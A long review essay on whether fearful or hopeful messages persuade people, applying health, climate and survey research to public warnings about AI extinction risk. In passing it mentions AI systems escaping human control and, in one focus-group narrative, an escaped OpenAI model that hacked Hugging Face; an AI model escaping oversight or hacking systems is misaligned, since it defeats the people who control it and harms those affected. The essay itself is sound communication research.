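Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that there were "no identified circumstances under which [fear appeals] backfire". This conclusion is about averages for different kinds of messages and audiences, and some individual experiments did produce negative results. In an experiment on HIV and condoms that Witte helped to run, the frightened group did worse than the comparison group (d = −0.32), even though the message contained efficacy information. The experiment had only 122 participants, so this could easily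 be chance. In another experiment, by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues and described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, images of children with diseases that vaccines prevent made people more likely to believe the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

The average effect of 0.29 probably overstates what a campaigner could expect. University students made up 145 of the 248 samples, and the average effect among them was 0.34, compared with 0.14 among the general population. That difference might be chance, but an effect of 0.14 would put the average frightened person above only about 56% of the comparison group. In addition, most of the experiments measured attitudes or intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions.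 Only one article measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference. In the 13 experiments covered by *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, threatening messages frightened people a great deal but had no clear effect on how they drove.

The meta-analysis compared frightening messages only with milder warnings, neutral texts or no message. Its results support using a frightening message over saying little or nothing about the danger, but they don't show whether a hopeful message would have worked better.

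### Does fear work without a remedy?

Two years earlier, the Dutch health psychologists Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Threatening communication*. They thought that most experiments on fear appeals could not test the theory properly. Testing whether the effect of fear depends on efficacy means varying both independently, which requires four groups. Some people read a mild warning and others a strong one, and half of each also receive something that raises their confidence in the remedy. Peters, Ruiter and Kok included only experiments of this kind that measured behaviour, and found just six.

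In these six experiments, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect of 0.31. When efficacy was low, the effect was negative and almost statistically significant. Raising efficacy also helped only when the threat was high, but then the effect was 0.71, which puts the average person above about 76% of the comparison group. These results suggest that someone who has already written a frightening message would change behaviour far more by improving the remedy it offers than by making it scarier.

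The two meta-analyses agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that frightening messages have a modest positive effect when they also convey efficacy. They disagree about frightening messages that don't convey efficacy, for which Tannenbaum and colleagues still found a positive effect of 0.21. One reason is that Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour, while Peters, Ruiter and Kok counted only behaviour, and a message can make someone dislike smoking without getting them to quit.

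Another reason is that the two teams measured efficacy differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether each message contained an efficacy statement, but a message without one can still reach people who know what to do. Most people already know, for example, that they can avoid a drunk-driving accident by taking a taxi. In Witte's model, people who receive no information about efficacy rely on what they already believe. Many of the messages that worked without an efficacy statement may therefore have worked because readers already knew how to respond.

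One of the two meta-analyses covers only six experiments, so one or two unusual results could change its average. The other, by Tannenbaum and colleagues, had far more data, but its comparison of messages with and without efficacy statements is not itself an experiment, because the messages also differed in topic, audience and much else. Later research on fear appeals and behaviour suggests that telling people whether the remedy works matters more than reassuring them that they can carry it out.

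When a danger has a familiar remedy, the optimistic result is probably the better guide. Few people know of anything they could do about superintelligence, so a warning that offers no remedy is more like the low-efficacy messages in the six experiments. This is a good reason for scientists to include a remedy, though it doesn't prove that a warning without one would backfire.

### Small differences between gains and losses

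A health message can also describe either what people gain by following a piece of advice or what they lose by ignoring it. A dentist might tell a patient that flossing will keep her gums healthy, or that not flossing will lead to gum disease. This is close to the equivalence framing that Tversky and Kahneman studied.

Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen published several meta-analyses comparing messages about the gains from acting with messages about the losses from not acting. In 2007 they combined 93 studies on preventing disease, with 21,656 participants, and found that gain messages were slightly more persuasive. The correlation was 0.03, which means the average person who read about gains would be more persuaded than about 52% of those who read about losses. This advantage came mostly from messages about dental hygiene. In 2009 they combined 53 studies on detecting disease, such as by cancer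 screening, with 9,145 participants. They found a similarly small advantage for loss messages, mainly for breast cancer.

These results are easy to exaggerate. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites the 93 studies as evidence that gain wording is more effective and persuasive, without mentioning how small the difference is. It also equates loss wording with fear appeals, but a message such as "You may miss the chance of healthy gums" mentions a loss and frightens hardly anyone. Tversky and Kahneman found a far larger difference, but their participants were choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble. Wording seems to matter much less to people who receive ordinary health advice.

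Scientists therefore have little to gain from worrying about whether to say that safety rules would "protect our future" or "prevent us from losing it". Whether they describe extinction or cures may matter more, because it changes what people learn. Research on climate change deals with a choice more like that one.

### Fear and hope about the climate

Like AI, climate change threatens whole societies, and no individual can stop it. Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole's "Fear Won't Do It" (2009) is one of the best-known arguments against frightening people about it. They drew on two British studies of images and symbols of climate change. In one, 30 people in Norwich discussed pictures and sorted them by how important they made climate change seem and how able people felt to do something about it. Pictures of disasters, such as drought and starving children, made the problem seem important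 but left people feeling helpless. Pictures of cycling or low-energy light bulbs made people feel more capable but made the problem seem less important.

This fits Witte's model well, because the disaster pictures raised threat without raising efficacy. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole accepted that fear attracts attention, but argued that it rarely produces lasting personal engagement. Their evidence came mostly from what small groups of people said about their reactions. It doesn't show what people did afterwards, or whether a frightening picture followed by a practical suggestion would have done better than either alone.

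In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer offered a different explanation of why dire messages might fail. Many people believe that the world is basically just and that people tend to get what they deserve. A climate catastrophe would contradict this belief because it would harm children who did nothing to cause it. People can keep the belief by deciding that the catastrophe isn't real.

Feinberg and Willer first measured how strongly 97 students in Berkeley believed in a just world. About three weeks later, the students read an article about global warming. The articles all began with the same scientific facts, but half ended with terrible consequences and half with possible solutions. Students who read the hopeful ending became less sceptical about global warming. Among those who read the dire ending, the ones who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical. In a second experiment,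 with 45 adults recruited online, some participants first unscrambled sentences about the world being fair, while others unscrambled sentences about it being unfair. Everyone then watched alarming videos. Those who had unscrambled the sentences about a fair world were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own carbon emissions.

Both samples were small. In the first experiment, the hopeful article was more pleasant to read and also gave readers a reason to think the problem could be solved. Its success might be due to this sense of efficacy rather than to hope, so a grim article with a good solution might do just as well. The same problem affects any comparison between a warning about AI that offers no remedy and a hopeful message full of solutions.

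Hope can also make people complacent. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding tested this in 2016, after news that global carbon emissions had stopped rising. They assigned 431 people to read an optimistic message about this progress, a pessimistic message or a neutral one. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to act on climate change than those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic message also did not make people feel more capable of helping, although that is the main reason campaigners give for spreading good news.

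Hornsey and Fielding tested only one kind of hopeful message, news of progress, which suggests that someone else is already dealing with the problem. Their result counts more against telling people that AI companies have safety under control than against Max Tegmark's 2018 talk, in which the good future depended on planning ahead.

A much larger experiment, published by Madalina Vlasceanu and more than 200 colleagues in 2024, shows how much the answer depends on what researchers measure. They tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented climate change in a gloomy way to arouse negative emotions. Another asked people to write a letter to someone in a future generation. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task. In this task, participants searched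 pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For every page they completed correctly, the researchers paid for a tree.

The gloomy message increased information sharing by about 12%, more than any of the other 10 interventions. But it also reduced the number of trees that people earned, which none of the interventions increased. The letter to a future generation raised policy support the most, but only by 2.6%. A campaigner could therefore count the gloomy message as the best or as a failure, depending on whether the goal was awareness or effort. However, the tree task is an unusual measure. Someone who is too upset to search for numbers might still vote differently, and the researchers did not track how people voted.

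More recent research suggests that a hopeful message works better when it is about acting together. Danielle Goldwert, Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans and measured whether people would support climate action publicly, politically or with money. The most consistently effective intervention stressed that people can achieve something collectively and that taking part feels good, rather than describing a wonderful or terrible future. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points, which is a large effect for a short message.

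### Judging extinction against a very good future

All of these experiments set fear against hope, but a hopeful picture of the future can also make a warning more serious by showing what people would lose. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of this idea with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The interesting question is whether the bigger difference is between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% dying and everyone dying.

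If the number of deaths is what matters, the first difference is bigger, because 80% is more than the remaining 20%. But if 80% die, the survivors can have children and rebuild, whereas extinction destroys the whole future. Someone who cares mainly about that future will think the second difference is bigger. Schubert and his colleagues described these people as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

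Most participants did not find extinction uniquely bad at first. The researchers asked some of the others to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could have a long future if it survived. They told another group that this future would be better than today in every conceivable way, with no war, crime or depression. The table shows how many people in each group found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

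| Sample | No prompt | Long-term future mentioned | Very good future described |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not tested | 77% |

Mentioning the long-term future roughly doubled the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, and describing a very good future raised it much further. Schubert and colleagues think people normally focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. In support of this, British participants were about twice as likely to find extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe made people unable to have children instead of killing them. In the American sample, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

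This is the best evidence that describing a good future can help a warning about extinction. A scientist who talks only about death may leave people thinking that extinction is slightly worse than a terrible war. Tegmark's picture of life flourishing for billions of years could explain why extinction would be far worse. But the experiment made the future much more appealing by having participants accept that utopia would follow if humanity survived, which a scientist can't promise. Participants also made a moral comparison, and the researchers didn't ask whether it made them more worried about AI or more willing to support a law.

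There is some reason to doubt that it would. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. But when another group of Americans ranked it against seven other goals, on average they put it behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and preventing car crashes.

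Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. When asked the same question about human extinction, this half gave a median of 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others, presumably because thinking about the city helped them see how much worse extinction would be. But they were no more willing than the others to spend limited resources on preventing extinction instead of on schools or hospitals.

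In another experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by how good or bad it would be. This didn't change their priorities either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5% instead of 12%. People can accept that extinction would be exceptionally bad, or that a small chance of it deserves attention, and still want the government to spend money on hospitals instead.

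### What carries over to AI

The advice to include a remedy probably applies to AI too. It fits the health experiments and some of the climate research, and Tannenbaum and Peters, who disagree about much else, both found that efficacy helps. The exact numbers are less useful for AI, because only 13 of Tannenbaum's samples were about the environment or society, and the confidence interval for their average effect of 0.24 ran from 0.02 to 0.45. Where researchers have tested messages about AI directly, their results should count for more than comparisons with health messages.

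Individuals can't protect themselves from superintelligence the way they can from most health risks, for example by quitting smoking or driving more slowly. People seem to believe the risk from AI can be reduced, but not that they can do much about it themselves. Coleman and colleagues found that 92% of Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. When another sample rated who could reduce it meaningfully, on a scale from 1 to 7, governments averaged 5.78 and ordinary citizens only 3.04.

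A campaigner could respond by asking people to try to influence the government, for example by writing a letter about a particular bill. Fear appeals tend to work better for one-time acts like this. But a letter about AI helps only if enough other people write and the government listens, whereas a vaccine protects the person who gets it even if nobody else does. The climate experiment on acting together may therefore be a better guide than most of the health research, though it was about a problem Americans already knew about.

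Unfamiliarity is another difference. Witte suggests that people often feel great fear and little efficacy when a danger is both dreadful and poorly understood, such as radioactive waste or a reactor accident. Superintelligence seems to be another such danger. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear sites, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened. People who hear about AI may similarly want to know what the plan is more than whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 10%.

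However, people may also ignore the risk from AI as they ignored radon, because they don't feel threatened. Someone who thinks superintelligence exists only in films won't worry about whether an off-switch would work. A campaigner who assumes that this person is paralysed by fear may offer remedies before giving them a reason to take the danger seriously. Under Witte's model, someone who feels no threat needs a different message from someone paralysed by fear, and a scientist who addresses the whole public has to speak to both at once.

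Some reactions that AI campaigners might welcome also count as failures under the model. Witte gives angry protests by people who live near a nuclear reactor as an example of controlling fear. But for someone who wants governments to stop a technology, an angry protest may be the right way to control the danger. If an AI warning makes people furious with the companies, researchers would have to look at what those people do next before deciding whether the warning failed.

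Expert disagreement makes it even harder to define when a warning about AI has failed. Doctors agree that smoking kills, so researchers can reasonably describe a smoker who dismisses a warning as defensive. But many AI researchers think extinction is very unlikely, and a reader who dismisses a warning about it may simply have found them more convincing. Unlike most smokers, a frightened reader who wants reassurance can also get it from respected experts.

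Health researchers can usually treat persuasion as success, because quitting smoking is good for the smoker. But if scientists persuade the public to support a ban on superintelligence and are wrong about the danger, people would lose the benefits of the technology. If the scientists are right and persuade no one, the harm could be far greater. They can't learn from experiments on fear or hope whether they are right about the danger.

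## What happened when alarming and hopeful messages about AI were tested?

Researchers have tested alarming and hopeful messages about AI only a few times. The study closest to the choice scientists face is a master's dissertation that Johanna Roniger wrote at Oxford in a single summer. She gave each of 1,200 Americans a fearful article about AI, a hopeful one, one that moved from fear to hope, or no article. She then asked them how great they thought the danger was and what should be done about it.

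### Fear, hope or both

All three articles said that AI is advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The fearful article discussed only these risks. The hopeful one also described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one began with the fearful message and ended with the hopeful one.

Readers of the hopeful article learned about the same possible catastrophe as everyone else, along with reasons to think that people could prevent it. This was not quite an opportunity frame, because the article's main subject was not the cures or prosperity AI might bring. Its hope is closer to the kind Yoshua Bengio offers when he talks about LawZero than to the kind in Max Tegmark's 2018 talk about life spreading through the cosmos.

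Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised these ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Readers of the fearful article were a third as likely to choose 1 as the control group, which read nothing. The fearful article also raised the share of people who chose 7 from 2% to 9%.

Roniger also asked readers what emotions they had felt and how credible they found the article, and used the answers to estimate why each article had the effect it did. The alarming article seems to have worked mainly by making people afraid, but readers also found it less credible than the other articles, which reduced its effect. A scientist who could frighten people without losing credibility might therefore have a larger effect.

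The results were different for regulation. Participants were asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support compared with the control group. Support was highest among those who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so the study does not show either that hope works better than fear for this purpose or that they work equally well. If the four groups had about 300 people each, two averages would have to differ by roughly a sixth of a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so a smaller advantage could easily go undetected.

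People who felt more afraid were more likely to support the agency, so it is surprising that the hopeful article did so well. Roniger attributes this to its readers finding it more credible and being more confident that regulation would work. In Kim Witte's model of fear appeals, this confidence would count as response efficacy. The mixed article did not do best, which is puzzling if fear and confidence both increase support. Perhaps its two halves weakened each other, or perhaps it was just a less persuasive article.

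Participants also read a short summary of different opinions about a six-month pause on some AI development, then said whether they would support one. The fearful article had the strongest effect on their answers. Feeling afraid went with more support for a pause, and feeling hopeful went with less. Someone who has just read that researchers are making progress on safety has less reason to want everyone to stop. Campaigners who want a regulator may be able to use either tone, but those who want a pause would probably lose some support by sounding hopeful. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause, has mostly used an alarming tone.

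The fearful and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say that they would look for more information about AI risk, or start a conversation about it, in the next six months. People who felt more fear or hope also reported stronger intentions. This counts against the idea that frightened people simply turn away, although even a frightened person can easily say they will read more about a danger.

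The evidence for the explanations about fear, credibility and confidence is weaker than the evidence from comparing the articles, because Roniger randomly assigned what people read but not how they reacted to it. Someone who already worries about AI will probably feel more afraid while reading and also be more supportive of a pause, even if the fear itself doesn't affect that support.

She also acknowledges that the study was her first of this kind, that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and that she found it hard to choose between statistical methods. A researcher who runs 20 tests at the usual threshold should expect about one positive result by chance, even if none of the effects is real. She wrote all the articles herself to keep them similar, but she used only one for each tone, so readers may have reacted to a particular fact or example instead of the fear or hope.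 She had not published the dissertation when she described its results online, and she wrote that it was hard to base solid recommendations on it.

She suggested further research on Republicans, who saw more risk from AI but were less willing to regulate it. Making them more afraid may not increase their support for regulation much, because they are already worried.

### Articles for and against AI

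Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen ran a larger experiment in May 2024 and published it in the journal *Science Communication* the next year. About 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI. Some then read a made-up news article of about 400 words, either "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All" or one about the risks. Both articles covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs, public safety and schools. For example, the benefits article promised teaching tailored to each pupil, while the risks article warned that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

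The table shows how far each article moved the average answer, on scales from 1 to 7, compared with people who read only the definition.

| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
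| How important is federal regulation of AI? | no clear change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand possible problems before releasing more AI? | no clear change | +0.31 |
| Does science solve problems rather than create new ones? | no clear change | −0.22 |

The published paper gives identical figures for the second and third questions, which may be a coincidence or an error, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on them. The article about risks had at least twice as much effect as the one about benefits, and was the only one to change what people thought about regulation.

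The last row is particularly concerning for scientists because people who had read about the dangers of AI also had less faith in science's ability to solve problems. However, the question was about what science does, not whether people trust the scientists who warn them.

Palm and her colleagues removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article they were given. The control group had no article to skip, so it probably included more impatient people than the other two groups, which could explain part of the difference. Each article also made several points, so it is impossible to tell which of them changed people's minds. The risks described were mostly errors, surveillance and lost skills, and people may react differently to a warning that AI might kill everyone than to one that it might harm schools.

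An earlier experiment did mention the end of humanity, but only in a single sentence. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) combined short texts with pictures. One text said that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and another that it "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read the positive sentence, 55% among those who read the negative one and 58% among those who read neither. Most people have already heard both ideas in films, so one more sentence was unlikely to change many minds.

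Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested longer messages about a narrow subject, AI's effect on energy use. They told some of 2,142 Americans that AI can save energy, for instance in buildings, and others that AI uses as much electricity as whole countries. They registered their main predictions in advance, which makes it harder to test many things and report only the successes.

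On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive message raised people's ratings of AI's effect on the environment by about 21 points, and the negative one lowered them by about 29. Although the negative message was only about energy, it also made people about 11 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity in general. The positive message had no wider effect of this kind. Brodeur and colleagues point out that their positive text discussed particular technologies while the negative one discussed AI more broadly, which might explain the difference.

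Support for environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. It rose by 5.4 points after the negative message and fell by 4.2 after the positive one, but the fall was not statistically significant. Neither this experiment nor the one by Palm and her colleagues provides strong evidence that scientists who promise benefits reduce public support for rules, though a small effect is possible.

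Brodeur and colleagues also varied the source of the messages. Half came from a scientist and half from a news outlet, and this made almost no difference to what people believed or which policies they supported. A scientist may still be more persuasive than a journalist when warning about extinction, because readers can't check such a claim against what they already know. But scientists shouldn't assume that their title will make them much more persuasive.

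Grand promises may also be less persuasive than modest ones. Teneo, a consultancy, tested arguments in favour of AI in a randomised survey of 2,004 British adults (*Persuasion with Precision*, 2026). Practical improvements to the health service, such as shorter waiting times, persuaded people more than dramatic visions of a transformed society, across age groups and political divides. This result suggests that Dario Amodei was right to leave out uploaded minds and space travel, which he worried would put people off. However, Teneo wanted to help its readers argue for AI, so its survey doesn't show whether modest promises would make anyone support safeguards.

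### Arguments that AI could destroy humanity

In 2024 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Nathan Young tested ten arguments they had collected for why AI might destroy humanity. They were curious whether the public would dislike the same ones they did. Over four rounds they surveyed about 570 Americans, first asking how likely it was that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each person then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

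In the first round, the arguments appeared to backfire. Many people lowered their estimates, often despite describing the argument as fairly compelling. Grace and Young came to suspect that the cause was the counterarguments they had listed under each argument. When people saw the counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. When Grace and Young removed them, estimates rose on average.

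But in the main round, with 500 people and no counterarguments, the average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%. Of those people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. If the 175 people who changed their estimate had each tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would still happen about 7% of the time. The arguments may have persuaded a few people, but it is hard to be sure.

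Grace and Young also included a fake argument as a control. It had the same introduction as the others, about how AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, yet it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the risk. A campaigner who asks people whether a message is compelling may therefore learn very little about whether it changes what they believe.

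The argument that experts are worried was the least effective at raising people's estimates of the risk, although campaigners use it constantly. One plausible explanation, offered by a reader of the results, is that the argument implied experts put the risk at around 5%, while the median participant had started at 11%, so many participants would have learned that experts were less worried than they were. Scientists who cite the median from a survey of researchers should therefore consider what their listeners already believe. A figure of 5% or 10% may shock someone who has never considered the danger but comfort someone who came out of a film thinking the risk was 30%.

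Participants gave much lower probabilities when they chose from buttons with ranges than when they typed a number or used a slider. Young thought the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Grace called the survey "small and scrappy", and warned that she and Young had done no careful analysis or error checking. Unlike most tests of AI warnings, though, it included a message that shouldn't work.

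Wilson's pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, shows how different the results can look without a control group. He had 100 Americans read one of four short texts about AI risk and answer questions, which took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% reported being more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% reported being more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that public opinion on AI risk is easy to influence.

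That conclusion is much too strong. He asked people whether the text had changed their minds, instead of asking for their views before and after they read it. They could choose from three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned", and they knew from the survey which answer he hoped for. Twenty of them were his friends and relatives. Participants in the AI Impacts survey had to give a number twice, and only one in five raised it.

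In Wilson's study, a story about gradually losing control of AI had the highest average, followed by the text about worried experts, but the differences between the four texts were small enough that they could be due to chance. The story's result may be a reason to run a proper test, with a few hundred people for each text.

### Before and after a warning

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of existential risks, studied how people respond to real media reports. Otto's *Paper Summary* (2023) describes its first study, in which Alexia Georgiadis surveyed Americans and Dutch people before and after they saw a report about existential risk from AI. A second study, *AI X-risk in the News*, compared newspaper articles and videos, and asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Median concern rose by more than 2.5 points among those given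 an item from The Economist. The study suggests that trusted outlets may be better at raising concern.

The explanation based on trust could be right, but the items differed in much more than where they appeared. To test the effect of trust, the Observatory would have had to show people the same article under The Economist's name and under the name of an outlet they trust less. Everyone in the first study also received a warning, so there was no comparison group to show how much people's answers would have changed without one. Merely asking people twice about an unfamiliar danger may make them take it more seriously.

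Another problem, raised by a commenter on *Paper Summary*, is that participants from the survey platform Prolific tend to be more liberal and better educated than the average American. Several other studies of AI messages also used Prolific.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were a person who thinks and decides changes what people believe about it. The researchers, from New York University and Boston University, randomly assigned 718 participants to read packets that used such language or avoided it, and found almost no difference in their beliefs. They also needed to show that a single reading session could change people's views at all, so they gave another 97 participants a frightening "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles. One excerpt compared AI to the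 power of nuclear weapons and described the clock as ticking.

Those 97 people came away with a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI systems safe. The loss of confidence suggests that warning about AI to win support for safety tests can make people doubt that the tests work. Roniger's hopeful article seems to have had the opposite effect on views of regulation.

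The evidence for this fall in confidence is weaker than it looks, however. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the later questions invited gloomier answers, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever people had read. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable. The packet did not clearly change how much people feared losing control of AI, which is surprising for a text about catastrophe, but those questions also changed and the result was inconclusive.

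Hou and colleagues concluded that people may respond more to the substance of a text than to its style. This suggests that the facts scientists include may matter more than how dramatic they sound. The study is only indirect evidence about tone, because describing AI as a person is just one kind of style.

The most intensive warning anyone has measured was probably Nate Soares's appearance at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised common objections, and answered questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026) report a survey of the audience before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both times.

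In the survey, audience members estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average answer rose from 50.5% before the talk to 56.9% afterwards. Even before the talk, they were much more worried than the researchers whom AI Impacts had asked a similar question in 2023, whose average answer was 16.2%. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer after the talk, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change. People who knew less about the subject changed their answers more.

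| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two of the experts changed their answers, so little can be concluded from them. The rest of the pattern is more convincing, and it is what one would expect if people were learning something, since newcomers have more to learn. But Kestin and Soares asked people how familiar they were with the arguments only after the event, and those who had just changed their minds may have concluded that they had known very little before.

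When asked in the words of the Center for AI Safety's statement, almost everyone agreed that reducing the risk from AI should be a global priority. Because agreement was already so high, it rose only from 93% to 96%, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

The survey had no control group, and people who choose to spend an evening on a book with this title are not typical of the public. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and add that attendees may have felt some pressure to sound more worried after the talk, even though they answered anonymously. They were also evaluating their own event. The survey therefore can't show that a blunt warning works on people who wouldn't attend such a talk, or that it works better than a gentler one.

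In the first round of the AI Impacts survey, counterarguments seemed to make people less worried. Kestin raised counterarguments too, but the audience still became more worried. One difference is that Soares was there to answer them. Scientists who write articles may want to reply to the obvious objections rather than ignore them or list them without comment.

Advocates continue to test messages less formally. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk as they heard them. Men and women on both sides liked a narrative that began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, moved to the escaped OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. The results don't show which parts of the narrative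 were necessary, and people who like a message may be no more persuaded than those who found the music argument compelling.

### How much people changed, and for how long

The most consistent finding is that reading about the dangers of AI makes people think worse of it. This happened in the experiments by Roniger, by Palm and her colleagues, and by Brodeur and colleagues, which used very different texts. In all three, warnings also raised support for regulation. Among hopeful messages, praise for AI left support for regulation unchanged or perhaps slightly lower, while reasons to think that people can reduce the danger raised it.

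These experiments offer little evidence that talking about cures and prosperity leads listeners to conclude that AI needs safeguards. Scientists who want to sound hopeful would probably do better to explain what the safeguards are and why they might work. But nobody in these studies read a true opportunity frame, which might work better than plain praise.

Most changes in belief were small, especially when people had to give a probability. In the AI Impacts survey, an argument raised the average estimated probability of extinction or disempowerment by about 1 percentage point. An hour with Soares raised it by about 6 points. In both cases, more than 60% of people didn't change their answer.

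Opinions about policy also change less than opinions about AI itself. In the experiment by Palm and her colleagues, the article about risks changed support for developing AI by about 11% of the scale, but changed how important people thought regulation was by less than 4%. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, the negative message changed beliefs about the environment by about 15% of the scale and support for regulation by less than 3%. Part of the reason may be that most people already favour regulating AI. A change of 3% of the scale can still matter if it affects millions of voters and lasts until an election.

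These studies don't show that the effect would last, because participants in the three experiments, the AI Impacts survey, the Harvard survey and the study by Hou and colleagues gave their final answers soon after the message. Outside a study, people hear others dismiss the danger and turn their attention to other things. They may also hear the same warning many times, and Hou and colleagues point out that repeated exposure could have effects that a single session misses.

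The researchers did not observe behaviour either. They asked people what they believed, which policies they supported, which thermostat they would prefer or whether they intended to learn more. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, even the Social Change Lab's trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026 measured only willingness to act. This matters because, in the large climate experiment that paid for trees, the gloomy message raised sharing but lowered effort. An AI researcher could include a link for writing to a member of Congress and count how many participants use it, then send everyone a second questionnaire a month later. Roniger's readers were slightly more likely to say they would bring up AI risk with someone in the next six months, but her study ended before she could find out whether they did.

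## Do warnings of extinction work better or worse than warnings of everyday harm?

Some critics of extinction warnings say the warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Others say the warnings don't interest most people, and that campaigners would win more support by talking about jobs or children. Testing these two complaints requires different evidence. They are also hard to reconcile, because people are unlikely to be distracted by a warning that doesn't interest them.

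### The distraction argument

FLI's 2023 pause letter cited the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". A "stochastic parrot" is a language model that strings words together according to patterns in its training text, without understanding them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who were among the paper's authors, rejected the letter in a reply published within days through DAIR, a research institute that Gebru founded (DAIR, 2023).

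They named three harms they thought the letter left out. AI companies exploit workers and take other people's data to make products that enrich a few firms. Synthetic text and images spread prejudice and make it harder to know what is true. Power is also becoming concentrated among very few people. They argued that the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data, label synthetic media and be accountable for what their systems produce.

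The reply was a little unfair to the letter, which did ask about propaganda and job losses. The letter also proposed watermarks for synthetic media, which the critics supported. But they objected to its hopeful passages too, warning against "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", so Max Tegmark could not have satisfied them by emphasising opportunity instead. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell made the moral argument that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

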